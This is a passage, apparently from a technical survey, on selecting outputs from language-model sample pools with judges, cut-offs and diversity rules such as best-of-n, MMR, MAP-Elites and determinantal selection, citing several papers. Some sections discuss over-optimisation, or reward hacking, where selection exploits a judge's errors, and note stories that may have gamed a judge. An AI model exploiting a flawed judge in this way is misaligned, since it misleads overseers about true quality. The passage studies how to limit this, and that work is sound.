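1. Draw a pool for each of a few dozen typical prompts, with perhaps 200 candidates in each, and have the judge score them all.
2. Choose several hundred candidates from across the whole range of scores. Ask people who can't see the scores to mark which are acceptable and sort them into modes.
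3. For each possible cut-off, calculate the acceptance rate, the share of survivors that people accept, and the coverage at the planned pool size. If the labelled sample contains more candidates from some score ranges than the pools do, weight the results to correct for this.
4. Plot human quality and coverage against the acceptance rate, and choose a point that suits the use.

The labelled sample must include low-scoring candidates, because labelling only the candidates that pass the filter can't reveal a mode that the judge always rejects. If people mark 30 candidates in one mode as acceptable and none reaches the cut-off, the mode's true pass rate is probably below 10%. A larger pool might recover the mode if the rate is just under 10%, but if the judge never passes it, the designer needs a lower cut-off or a different judge.

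Small samples also make nearby cut-offs hard to tell apart. If people accept 90 of 100 labelled survivors, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. The coverage estimate is even less reliable for rare answers, because the labelled sample will miss some modes.

How strict the filter should be depends on what happens to a bad answer. On a brainstorming shortlist, a user can quickly skip a bad suggestion but can't see the good ones the filter removed, so a loose cut-off makes sense. When a pipeline sends one answer straight to a user, a bad answer does more harm and only one sample per request has to survive, so the filter can be stricter. Variety across many requests then depends on how common each kind of answer is among the survivors, and the main limit on strictness is the risk that nothing survives. With 100 samples, that happens 0.6% of the time if the filter accepts 5%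 of samples, and 37% of the time if it accepts 1%. In those cases, the pipeline can draw more samples, which keeps the base model's variety, or use the aligned model's own answer, which brings back that model's narrow output for those requests only.

Wang and colleagues likewise argue that no fixed balance between variety and quality suits every task. A designer can make the choice explicit by deciding how many good answers are worth losing to avoid one bad one. If that number were four for the commonsense statements, the best collection would be the one with 4.4 million. Filtering down to that size removes about two good statements for each bad one, but the next step in filtering removes five. This calculation treats all good statements as equally valuable, so a designer who cares about variety should also count the modes lost.

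When the samples that pass the filter will train another model, it's better to try several cut-offs and test the trained models. *R3S* (2026) did this for a model learning from translated problems, keeping only problems that the model could solve often enough in English. The main score was 44.1% with no filter, 46.6% when the model had to solve a problem at least a sixth of the time, and 47.4% at a third. It fell to 45.3% at a half because too few problems remained.

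A single cut-off may also be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others. *FineWeb2* (2025) adapted English web-text filters to other languages, which raised a similar problem. It compared several options by training models on the filtered text, including keeping the English cut-off, removing the same fraction of text as in English, and setting the cut-off the same number of standard deviations from the average. In a selection pipeline, removing the same fraction of answers for every prompt would correct for a judge that scores all answers to one prompt low. But it would also discard good answers when most answers to a prompt are good and keep bad ones when most are bad, so the labelled sample should include both kinds of prompt.

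The filter could also use a separate cut-off for each mode. *DRAGON* (2026), a system that assigns topics to collections of software code, compared a single confidence threshold with a separate one for each topic. Separate thresholds reduced the share of topics it never assigned from 15.1% to 6.9%, but its overall accuracy score fell from 60.8% to 58.1%. A pipeline could lower the cut-off for lake towns if people rated them as highly as canyons but the judge rated them lower. It would first need a reliable way to sort new candidates into modes, which is easier for holiday destinations than for stories.

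## Why a larger pool can mislead the judge

Under best-of-n, extra samples give the judge more chances to make a serious mistake, which the coverage calculations in the last section do not account for. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and in a large enough pool the second can become the main reason. Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, is the fall in true quality caused by selecting too strongly on an imperfect score.

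Adding samples can make the results worse even when the pool is quite small. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that simulation, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples. In the paper's own test of a reward model trained on little data, it got worse beyond 32.

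### A rare defect

Suppose the true quality of a base model's samples is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge adds a random error with the same spread. On average, half of the winning sample's score is real quality and half is error. Both keep rising as the pool grows, so this kind of error reduces the benefit of a larger pool but doesn't reverse it.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a defect that raises the judge's score. For the holiday request, such a candidate might be a polished account of a national park that doesn't exist. Its true quality is −3 but the judge gives it 8, so the judge picks it whenever it is in the pool. The table is calculated from these invented numbers.

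| Pool size | Pools containing the defect | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | True quality without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.7 | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.0 | −3.0 | 2.7 |

True quality peaks at a pool of about 60 samples. The winner's score keeps rising after that, so a designer who watched only the scores would think the pipeline was improving.

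A threshold filter that returns a random survivor behaves differently, because the defect's share of the survivors doesn't depend on the pool size. If 5% of candidates pass, 2% of the survivors are defective, but raising the cut-off until only 0.5% pass increases that share to 20%. The over-optimisation comes from the stricter cut-off, so drawing more samples at the same cut-off doesn't make it worse.

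### The coverage coefficient

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much a judge's errors can cost. They compare the selector's output with a target distribution t, which describes the answers a better selector would give. The coverage coefficient measures how far the target is from the sampling model's distribution p:

C = Σ t(y) × t(y)/p(y)

A lower C is better, and despite its name, C does not count the acceptable modes that survive a filter. C is 1 if the target is the sampling model itself. If the target contains only acceptable answers, in the proportions the model already gives them, C is 1 divided by the acceptance rate. In the earlier three-answer example, where 40% of samples were good, C is 2.5. If the target gave the usual and unusual good answers equally often, C would be 3.3, because the target would put more weight on an answer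 the model seldom gives.

The other quantity is the judge's error, ε. Its square is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the true quality, taken over the model's samples. Let R be the highest possible score. Once N is large enough, the true quality that best-of-n loses relative to the target is at most, up to a constant factor,

R × C × log(R/ε) / N + ε × √N

The first term shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a larger pool is also more likely to contain rare outputs on which the judge may be badly wrong. With R = 1, C = 50 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the sum is 0.60 at 100 samples, 0.37 at 1,000 and 1.0 at 10,000. The bound guarantees nothing at 10,000 samples, because a loss of 1.0 is the whole range of the score.

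Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow roughly as √N, so the second term isn't just the result of a loose proof. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case loss of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks as ε. For an error ε of 0.01, these losses are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The judge's average error is a poor measure of its error on the rare candidates that matter most. In the national park example, the judge's mean squared error is 1.00 without the defect and 1.12 with it. Someone testing the judge on a few hundred random samples would probably not notice the difference, but the defect turns a gain from 1,000 samples into a loss.

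### Limiting what a high score can do

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the distribution

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

Candidates that score below λ get no weight, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line. A small β makes the rule greedier. The procedure is:

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Find the value of λ at which the average weight of the candidates is 1.
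3. Calculate M, the weight that a candidate with the highest possible score would get.
4. Go through a pool of N candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by M.
5. Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, return one more sample from the model.

The theory uses a fresh pool for step 4, but in the experiments they reused the first one.

In best-of-n, N sets both the computing budget and how strongly the judge's scores influence the selection. Here, β limits the weights, so N doesn't have to. Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the guaranteed level of quality doesn't fall as N grows. With the right β, the guarantee matches the best possible worst case up to a constant. The formula for that β requires C and ε, which designers usually don't know, so in practice they have to choose β by testing.

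In the national park example, with β = 0.1 and any large pool, the defect makes up about 6% of the output and the average true quality is about 1.1. Best-of-60 does better, at 1.4, but best-of-1,000 does far worse, at −1.1. Linear weighting matters here because soft selection, whose weight grows exponentially with the score, gives the defect 52% of the output at β = 1, even though the defect makes up only 0.1% of the samples.

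The method is also kind to variety. In the three-answer example, β = 0.5 gives the usual answer 76.5% of the output, the unusual one 23.5% and the poor one nothing. That is almost the same as the threshold filter's 75% and 25%, and much more varied than best-of-8's 94% and 4%. (These are calculations, since Huang and colleagues didn't measure variety.)

Their experiments used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems, and college mathematics and chemistry questions. They drew about 20,000 answers per question from each of several models, then repeatedly took random subsets to simulate smaller pools. They used reward models to select an answer from each subset and checked it against the known answer. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, relative to a single sample, for pools of up to 8,192 answers.

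| Sampling model | Weak judge: best-of-n | Weak judge: pessimistic | Strong judge: best-of-n | Strong judge: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The weak judge is OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the strong one is ArmoRM, which is several times larger. Best-of-8,192 was worse than not selecting when the weak judge was used, but with the strong judge it matched or beat the pessimistic method, clearly so for Mistral. Many of the differences on the other tasks were too small to be statistically reliable.

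The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers report its best β but fix best-of-n at a very large pool. They say that best-of-n performs about as well with a well-chosen N, and they attribute this to the tasks, whose answers are either right or wrong. In that case, the ideal target raises every right answer's probability by the same factor, and their theory predicts that a tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. The difference might be larger for open-ended writing, but their preliminary test on general instructions used only 128 prompts. The results are also not specific to base models, since the theory and experiments allow any model to supply the samples.

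### Favouring the centre of the pool

Jinnai and colleagues take another approach, which they call MBR-BoN. It adds a bonus to each candidate's score for resembling the rest of the pool:

score + β × average similarity to all N candidates

They measure similarity by comparing embeddings. The idea is that a candidate unlike all the others is more likely to be one the judge has misread. With β at zero the method is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns the most central candidate in the pool. They first tried a penalty based on the model's probabilities, which treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated outputs, but it seldom improved on best-of-n.

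Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 samples per prompt from two models, including a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They used three reward models to select samples and a stronger one to grade the results. They deliberately chose selectors that matched the grader poorly, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. The bonus improved on best-of-n in most settings, and they found that about ten prompts were enough to choose a useful β. All the evaluation was automatic, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the results.

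The bonus favors common answers, which reduces the variety the pipeline is meant to preserve. Suppose three quarters of the good candidates give the usual answer and one quarter the unusual one, with a similarity of 0.9 within each mode and 0.7 between them. The usual answer's average similarity is then 0.85 and the unusual one's is 0.75. At β = 1, the bonus gives the usual answer an advantage of a tenth of a point, the same gap that let best-of-8 nearly eliminate the unusual answer earlier. The tests used β values from 0.05 to 20, partly because reward models use different scales.

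A second problem is that the typical candidate in a base-model pool isn't necessarily good. If most candidates drift off the subject in similar ways, the bonus raises their scores. Applying it only to candidates that have passed a loose filter would help with this, but not with the loss of variety. Computing the bonus also requires comparing every pair, or about 8,000 comparisons for 128 candidates and 500,000 for 1,000.

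### Letting the judge reject every candidate

Best-of-n returns a sample even when every sample in the pool is bad. An ordinary reward model can't detect this because it is trained on comparisons, which, as Liu and colleagues explain, determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well, so no particular score means "good enough".

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let a labeller who sees two answers reject both instead of having to pick one. A reward model trained on these choices has a meaningful zero, since a positive score predicts that a labeller would prefer the answer to no answer. The ranking of the answers stays the same.

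Their selection method generates candidates in small batches. After each batch, it stops and returns the best candidate so far if that candidate exceeds a cut-off. If the budget runs out first, it can decline to answer. With batches of one and a fixed cut-off, this would be the threshold filter that keeps sampling until something passes.

The cut-off rises with the number of samples, because each extra bad candidate is another chance for a bad one to look good. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and a pool contains nothing else, it will find something to accept in about 28% of pools of 32. To correct for this, Rho and Lee collect scores on prompts where the model almost never succeeds, and let F(s) be the share of those scores at or below s. They then choose the cut-off τ for N samples so that

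F(τ)^N = F(0)

The judge is then as likely to accept something from a pool of N hopeless samples as it is to accept a single hopeless sample with a cut-off of zero. In the test, the cut-off τ rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32.

As ordinary best-of-n went from 1 sample to 32, the number of unacceptable answers that the judge accepted rose from 104 to 210. The answers' average true score rose too, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. Two batches of 16 with the rising cut-off gave these results:

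| Outcome | Best-of-32 | Two batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, and accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, but accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable, but rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, and rejected | 177 | 336 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, but the method also accepted 486 fewer good answers, about 3.3 for each bad one it avoided. That trade-off could be reasonable for a customer-service system that can pass a question to a person, but it's a poor one for a brainstorming tool. Rho and Lee also tried a fixed cut-off of zero, which cut running time by 22% and produced 225 false acceptances.

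The test was very small. The generator was a 270-million-parameter Gemma model that continued film reviews, and "acceptable" meant that a sentiment classifier labeled the continuation positive. Simulated choices replaced human labels. The paper reports using 1,000 prompts, but each column of its results adds up to 2,000. The direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic, but the 70% figure may not carry over to other tasks.

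### Whether base-model samples make it worse

Base models need larger pools, and size alone makes a pool more likely to contain a sample that misleads the judge. As calculated earlier, at a 2% acceptance rate a pool needs about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of containing an acceptable one. If one sample in 1,000 has a defect that makes the judge always choose it, 14% of those pools will contain such a sample. An aligned model with a 90% acceptance rate needs only two samples, so even if its defects were equally common, 0.2% of its pools would contain one.

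The judge may also be less accurate on text unlike its training data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tests this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on example answers. The researchers trained some reward models on comparisons from the existing preference dataset UltraFeedback, some on comparisons between Pythia's own answers, and some on mixtures of the two. A stronger reward model labelled the better answer in each pair, and random guessing would match its labels half the time.

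| Share of training prompts using Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Accuracy in the first row may have fallen from 76.2% to 58.7% partly because the pairs were harder, since two answers from the same model are often close in quality. But the last column uses the same kind of pairs throughout, and training on Pythia's answers raised accuracy there by seven points. The mixed reward model kept most of that improvement and lost almost no accuracy on UltraFeedback. A designer could therefore add comparisons between base-model samples to the judge's training data.

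Fine-tuning had already made this Pythia model's output more like ordinary answers. Raw base-model text might be even less familiar to the judge, although much of it is so poor that any competent judge would reject it. A judge could therefore be highly accurate on average across a base-model pool and still misjudge the few candidates that might score highest.

### When a program can check the answer

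A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a test suite does the same for a program. If the check is exact, ε is zero and the term that grows with N disappears from Huang and colleagues' bound, so a larger pool can only help. The check also introduces no preference among correct answers, because it is a threshold filter that passes all of them in their original proportions.

Researchers measure the potential of such a pipeline by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes. The earlier formula for drawing at least one acceptable sample gives the chance for each problem. The ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance on every problem, while a reward-trained one has an 80% chance on 70% of the problems and none on the rest:

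| Attempts | Base model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 24 attempts. This happens only if training has made some solutions very rare, and Kruszewski and colleagues found that it hadn't in one of their theorem-proving models.

A high pass@k is also weaker evidence of capability when the checker tests only the final answer. Random guessing on a four-option question has a pass@16 of 99%, so a model that guesses widely can look as capable as one that reasons correctly. Checking a whole formal proof avoids this problem.

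Test suites lie in between, because a faulty program can pass all the tests. If one sample in 10,000 is correct and one in 1,000 is wrong but passes, about 91% of the passing programs are wrong. A larger pool doesn't change that share, so the designer needs better tests.

A program can check whether a suggested holiday destination exists and is in the US, even though it can't decide whether the suggestion is appealing. Running that check first would remove Lisbon and the imaginary national park before the judge could overrate them.

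## Choosing a varied set instead of the single best

If a pipeline returns the three highest-scoring candidates, a traveller who asks for three holiday suggestions can get the Grand Canyon twice. To avoid this, the judge can be used only to decide which candidates are good enough, and a second rule can then choose a varied set from them.

### Random draws from the survivors

The simplest second rule picks survivors at random, so common modes still take most of the places. In the earlier example with ten modes, where the most common made up 30% of the pool, five random survivors cover only 3.6 modes on average if every mode passes equally often. Choosing a mode at random first, and then a candidate within it, avoids the repeats. When the pipeline returns a single answer, this method changes a 75–25 split between the usual and unusual answers to 50–50.

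*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a two-stage draw for choosing training questions. Filtering 59,000 questions for quality and difficulty left 24,496. To fill most of a final set of 1,000, the researchers repeatedly picked a subject area uniformly at random, then a question from that area, favouring those with longer reasoning.

If each mode has an equal chance, a mode with one mediocre survivor gets as much of the output as a mode with fifty good ones. A bad answer that the sorting has put in a mode of its own also gets an equal share. *Diverse Preference Optimization* goes further when it builds training pairs, picking the survivor that differs most from the other responses. If used for selection, that rule would often return an odd mistake that the judge had let through.

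### One place per cluster

If nobody has listed the modes in advance, a program can search for them by clustering the candidates' embeddings. K-means, a standard method, starts with k centres, assigns each candidate to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its candidates. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The pipeline then returns the highest-scoring candidate, or a fixed number of candidates, from each cluster.

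If the selection takes one answer from each cluster, a judge that scores every Grand Canyon answer slightly above every Acadia answer does no harm, because its scores are only used to compare answers within the same cluster.

Filtering has to come before clustering, or the final set will also include a sample from a cluster of forum threads about air fares. K-means also needs the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance. If k is five and the filtered samples cover three destinations, K-means has to split at least one destination, and if they cover ten, it has to merge some. The NoveltyBench procedure avoids this choice by opening new clusters as needed.

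### Penalising similarity

A greedy rule builds the set one candidate at a time. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which came from document search, starts with the best candidate and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

λ × quality − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to anything already chosen

Suppose candidate A has a quality of 1.0, B has 0.9 and C has 0.6. B is almost a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.95, while C's similarity to A is 0.2. The rule picks A first. At λ = 0.5, B then scores −0.025 and C scores 0.2, so C is picked second. At λ = 0.8, B scores 0.53 and C scores 0.44, so B is picked second. The second pick changes from C to B at a λ of about 0.71. A suitable λ depends on how the quality scores and similarities are scaled, so a designer has to find it by testing.

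### Archives with one best item per category

An archive is a table of categories that holds the best item found so far in each. The usual procedure is an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which *DéjàQ* (2026) uses to evolve mathematics problems for training:

1. Put a few starting items into their cells.
2. Pick an item from the archive and alter it to make a new one.
3. Find the new item's cell and score its quality.
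4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applied this to creative writing, using language models both to alter the texts and to judge them. In one test, a 13-billion-parameter model wrote stories about a spy and a politician, using stories from the archive as examples in its prompt. A second, fine-tuned model answered a yes-or-no question about each story's quality, and the score was based on the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Similar questions placed each story on a scale from romance to horror and another from happy to tragic.

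The researchers added up the best quality score in each cell. After 2,000 steps, the archive had a significantly higher total than every simpler method they tried. The difference was much smaller in human ratings. The closest comparison to an independent pool was repeated sampling from one fixed prompt with three examples. On a version of the total based on human ratings, the archive scored 0.772 and the fixed prompt 0.767, and people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher on average (4.13 against 3.90). The raters were the paper's authors and some colleagues, who didn't know which method had produced each text. For these short texts, sorting an ordinary pool into categories may be nearly as good as evolving an archive.

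A poetry test supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 wrote, classified and rated poems in a grid of five genres and five tones. The evolved archive scored 130 after 200 steps, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. But asking GPT-4 directly for a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well as the best evolved version. An archive is more useful when a designer can recognise a category but can't easily prompt for it.

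An archive also preserves only the differences that someone has named. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories included little about how the two characters dealt with each other. An archive of holidays sorted by region would keep both Maine and Minnesota, but every cell could still contain a trip to a national park.

Two 2026 papers change how the archive grows. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* evolves the numerical form of the prompt instead of the text. On creative writing, it reports filling 52% of the cells, compared with 37% for the 2023 method, and a total score 41% higher. *QD-Rec* drops fixed cells and has a language model judge whether each recommendation is new by comparing it with its nearest neighbours in the archive. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but the average distance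 in meaning between its entries barely changed after about 100 evaluations. The researchers think the later entries were distinct ideas within a region the archive already covered. These entries may add real variety that an average distance can't detect, or the novelty check may be too easy to pass.

### Determinantal selection

A determinantal point process gives every possible set of candidates a weight and favours sets whose members are both good and different. The weight of a set is

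(product of its members' qualities) × (determinant of their similarity matrix)

The similarity matrix has a row and a column for each member. Each entry is the similarity between two members, with 1s on the diagonal. For two candidates with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so the weight is q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s²). The three candidates from the MMR example give:

| Pair | Product of qualities | 1 − s² | Weight |
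|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.0975 | 0.088 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.576 |

B is much better than C, but A and C together have more than six times the weight of A and B, because B adds so little to A. A pipeline can return the set with the highest weight, or draw a set at random with probability proportional to its weight. If B and C also have a similarity of 0.2, that pair has a weight of 0.518, and a random draw returns A and C 49% of the time, B and C 44%, and the near-copies A and B 7%.

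Geometrically, each candidate is an arrow whose direction represents its meaning and whose squared length is its quality. The formula weights a set by the squared volume of the box its arrows span. Two candidates with nearly the same meaning span almost no volume, so they get little weight as a set even if both are high quality.

A determinant also detects repetition that an average distance misses. For example, four equally good answers might form two pairs of near-copies, with a similarity of 0.95 within each pair and 0 between pairs. Their average similarity is 0.32 and their determinant is 0.0095. Four answers that all have a similarity of 0.32 to one another have the same average but a determinant of 0.62, about 65 times as high.

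In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit, rewarding it for variety as well as quality. With no reward for variety, the model tended to recommend one city repeatedly. When they measured variety by average distance, two cities dominated 100 recommendations. When they used a determinant instead, the recommendations were the most varied of any version they tried.

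### PoolDPP

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) applies determinantal selection to finished samples from a language model. Its method, PoolDPP, draws a pool, computes an embedding for each candidate and selects a set. Choosing 10 from a pool of 400 allows about 26 quintillion sets, so the program can't score them all. One version draws a set at random with the correct probabilities, without listing the sets. The other, a greedy version, starts with the highest-quality candidate and keeps adding the one that increases the set's weight most. The greedy version takes 13 milliseconds on a pool of 400, which takes about 20 seconds to generate.

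No judge is involved. The quality of a candidate is its probability under the model that wrote it, raised to the power 1/T. A low T strongly favours probable texts, while a high T makes the qualities nearly equal and leaves the choice to the determinant. (This T acts on whole texts during selection and is separate from the sampling temperature.)

The main test used 50 open-ended prompts from FineWeb, a collection of web text. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct generated 400 candidates for each prompt, and each method selected ten of them. The K-means method selected the most probable text in each of ten clusters. The table shows the average log-probability of the selected texts and the logarithm of the determinant, which would be zero if all ten texts were completely dissimilar. These figures come from one of the ten pools the researchers drew for each prompt.

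| Method | Log-probability | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary samples | −82.2 | −5.11 |
| K-means, sampling temperature 0.8 | −30.0 | −5.70 |
| K-means, sampling temperature 1 | −39.8 | −4.67 |
| Greedy PoolDPP, T = 10 | −34.4 | −4.40 |
| Greedy PoolDPP, T = 50 | −39.7 | −2.30 |
| Greedy PoolDPP, T = 500 | −60.1 | −0.87 |

At a log-probability of about −40, greedy PoolDPP chose much more varied sets than K-means. With a pool sampled at a lower temperature, K-means chose more probable but less varied texts, so neither method is better on both measures at every setting. The random version of PoolDPP did worse than K-means at moderate levels of variety, though it can return different sets from the same pool. Greedy PoolDPP has an advantage in this comparison because it directly maximises a combination of the two quantities in the table, so the researchers also measured variety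 with a different embedding model and by counting repeated words. Greedy PoolDPP still gave the most varied sets.

The researchers also asked a language model, Qwen3-8B, to pick ten diverse and good candidates from a set of 40. K-means, given the same 40, did better on both diversity (a log-determinant of −3.58 against −6.16) and quality (a log-probability of −69.4 against −71.5). This isn't a direct comparison with PoolDPP. Qwen3-8B also couldn't see the embeddings or probabilities used to score its choices, and the researchers didn't ask people which set they preferred.

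The gains were smaller on tasks with correct answers. One test used ambiguous database questions such as "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office", which could mean that either the employees or the managers work there. Each method picked three queries from a pool of 200. The greedy version found 25.1% of the valid readings, compared with 24.6% for MMR, 24.0% for K-means and 23.3% for ordinary sampling. The pools contained at most 42% of the readings on average.

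For school mathematics problems, each method chose ten solutions from 100. At least one was correct for 91.5% of problems with PoolDPP, 90.5% with K-means and 92.5% with ordinary sampling, so PoolDPP's extra variety didn't help. On 100 harder problems, the greedy version of PoolDPP improved on ordinary sampling (77.7% compared with 73.5%), but the test did not show a difference between it and K-means (76.3%).

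### Replacing likelihood with a judge's score

An aligned model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, generated the pools for all the main PoolDPP tests. Two other aligned models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated pools for repeats of the first test. With a base-model pool, likelihood would be a poor measure of quality because it favours typical text, and a designer wants a judge without that preference. Likelihood also favours short texts, including samples that stop too soon.

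A judge's score r can replace it. Scores can be negative and weights can't, so a natural choice of quality is exp(r/β), as in soft selection. For a random draw, the probability of a set S is then proportional to

(product of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over the set) × (determinant of its similarity matrix)

where p is the base model's probability. With only one answer in the set, the determinant is 1 and the formula is exactly soft selection. In practice the program never has to compute p, because common answers already appear more often in the pool. The greedy version leaves p out altogether, so a mode with one good candidate can compete equally with a mode that has fifty.

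The determinant limits the damage from a small bias in the judge. Suppose A is already in the set and we are choosing between B, the near-copy, and C, the different answer, for the second place. With the similarities above, C is chosen unless the judge scores it more than 2.3β below B. At β = 0.1 that threshold is 0.23 points, so the 0.1-point gap that mattered under best-of-8 would no longer keep C out. At β = 0.02 the threshold is only 0.046 points, and the same gap would exclude C.

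Over-optimisation also does less harm when choosing a set than when choosing a single sample. If the judge overrates the imaginary national park, the greedy rule still picks it first, but further copies add almost nothing, so the mistake takes up only one of the ten places.

Chen and colleagues derived the same formula as the ideal result of training a model with a reward and a determinant together, when the settings for the penalty and the variety are equal. In their experiments, they trained models rather than selecting from pools, and found more variety with little or no loss of quality in summaries, stories, instructions and mathematics. This supports combining a reward with a determinant, but leaves untested whether a judge's scores are reliable enough across a base-model pool, where the quality varies far more.

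### What the embedding treats as different

Clusters, penalties and determinants all depend on the similarity measure, which may not reflect the differences that matter. To check this, the PoolDPP researchers edited solutions to mathematics problems, changing either the final answer or only the wording, such as "So" to "Therefore". With the embedding model from their mathematics test, changing the answer moved the embedding further than changing the wording in only 5% of comparisons. A rule using that model would usually treat two phrasings of one solution as more different than a right answer and a wrong one.

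Instructing the embedding model to focus on the answer and the arithmetic raised the figure to 15%. For edits that changed an arithmetic operation, the figure rose from 35% to 84%. However, the selected sets were no more likely to contain a correct solution. Adding each solution's final answer to its embedding as a separate feature worked much better. At least one of the ten chosen solutions was then correct for 97.5% of problems, close to the 98.7% whose pools contained one. For holidays, the equivalent would be to extract each candidate's destination and compare destinations directly.

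### Noise that looks like variety

A rule that rewards difference will tend to choose garbled answers, because they resemble nothing else in the pool. If the earlier example also had a garbled candidate D, with a quality of 0.3 and no similarity to A, the pair A and D would weigh 0.3, well below the 0.576 of A and C. But raising the selection temperature T flattens the qualities, and above a T of about 17, the pair A and D outweighs A and C.

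In PoolDPP's mathematics results, 12% of pairs of solutions among ten ordinary samples gave different final answers, compared with 31% among the ten that the greedy version chose at T = 500. Each problem has one correct answer, so every pair with different answers includes at least one mistake. The share of pairs that reached the same answer by different reasoning stayed between 9% and 12% for every method. The model generated the greedy version's pool at a slightly higher sampling temperature, which may explain part of the increase in differing answers.

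Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested a rule that rewards only difference. It represents each answer by h, a list of 512 numbers taken from the model's internal state and averaged over the answer's tokens. After a random first choice, it keeps adding the answer with the largest value of

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ is a matrix that summarises the answers already chosen. The value is large when h points in a direction they don't cover. This is almost the greedy determinantal rule without a quality score, because adding the answer with the largest value also increases the determinant of Σ the most.

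Tuyls and colleagues counted how many chosen answers a program had to check before finding a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the rule improved this count by over 50% on four of the five tasks. The strongest models almost always benefited, but the weakest gained nothing or did worse, and the benefit disappeared when the pool was sampled at a temperature of 1.5. They suspect that the rule treats incoherent answers as novel. A raw base-model pool probably resembles the weak models' answers and the high-temperature samples more than the cases where the rule worked.

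Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *D5P4*, found a similar limit in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps. At each step, they selected among the partly finished texts. As they put more weight on variety, the texts at first became more varied without becoming less fluent, but then their quality fell sharply. The drop came later with a determinantal rule than with an MMR-style penalty.

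One remedy is to remove outliers before selecting for variety. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) found that further training a model on its own mathematics solutions could reduce accuracy if the solutions were selected for variety alone. They therefore discarded the solutions whose embeddings were furthest from the rest, then chose greedily for variety. With 50 samples per school mathematics problem, a measure of variety in wording among correct solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.44, and accuracy hardly changed (71.8% and 71.6%).

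In a base-model pool, an outlier test could discard the unusual answers that the pipeline is meant to find. If one answer is a lake town and the rest are canyons, for example, the lake town is an outlier. A loose quality filter is better suited because it evaluates the text itself. Once it removes the obvious failures, the selection rule can treat all the remaining answers as equally good, so the judge's other preferences don't affect the mix.

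### Asking the judge for less

If the judge only has to decide whether each candidate is good enough, it can answer questions about defects instead of giving a score. For the holiday request, it might check whether the text is garbled or stops midway, and whether it recommends a place in the US. Every candidate without a defect passes. The judge can't rank a good canyon above a good lake town this way, although it could still find more "defects" in unfamiliar writing.

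The argument for this design is mostly theoretical, but *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* offers some indirect support. The story judge's scores generally agreed with people's, but the agreement dropped among texts scoring between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that some texts had exploited the judge. Whatever the cause, ranking those texts by score would have sorted them largely by error, while a pass mark would have treated them as equal.

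Another option is to use several judges with different tastes. The result depends on how the pipeline combines their decisions. As a hypothetical example, suppose three judges each independently pass 40% of good but unusual answers and 5% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good unusual answers that pass | Bad answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 78% | 14% |
| At least two | 35% | 0.7% |
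| All three | 6% | 0.01% |

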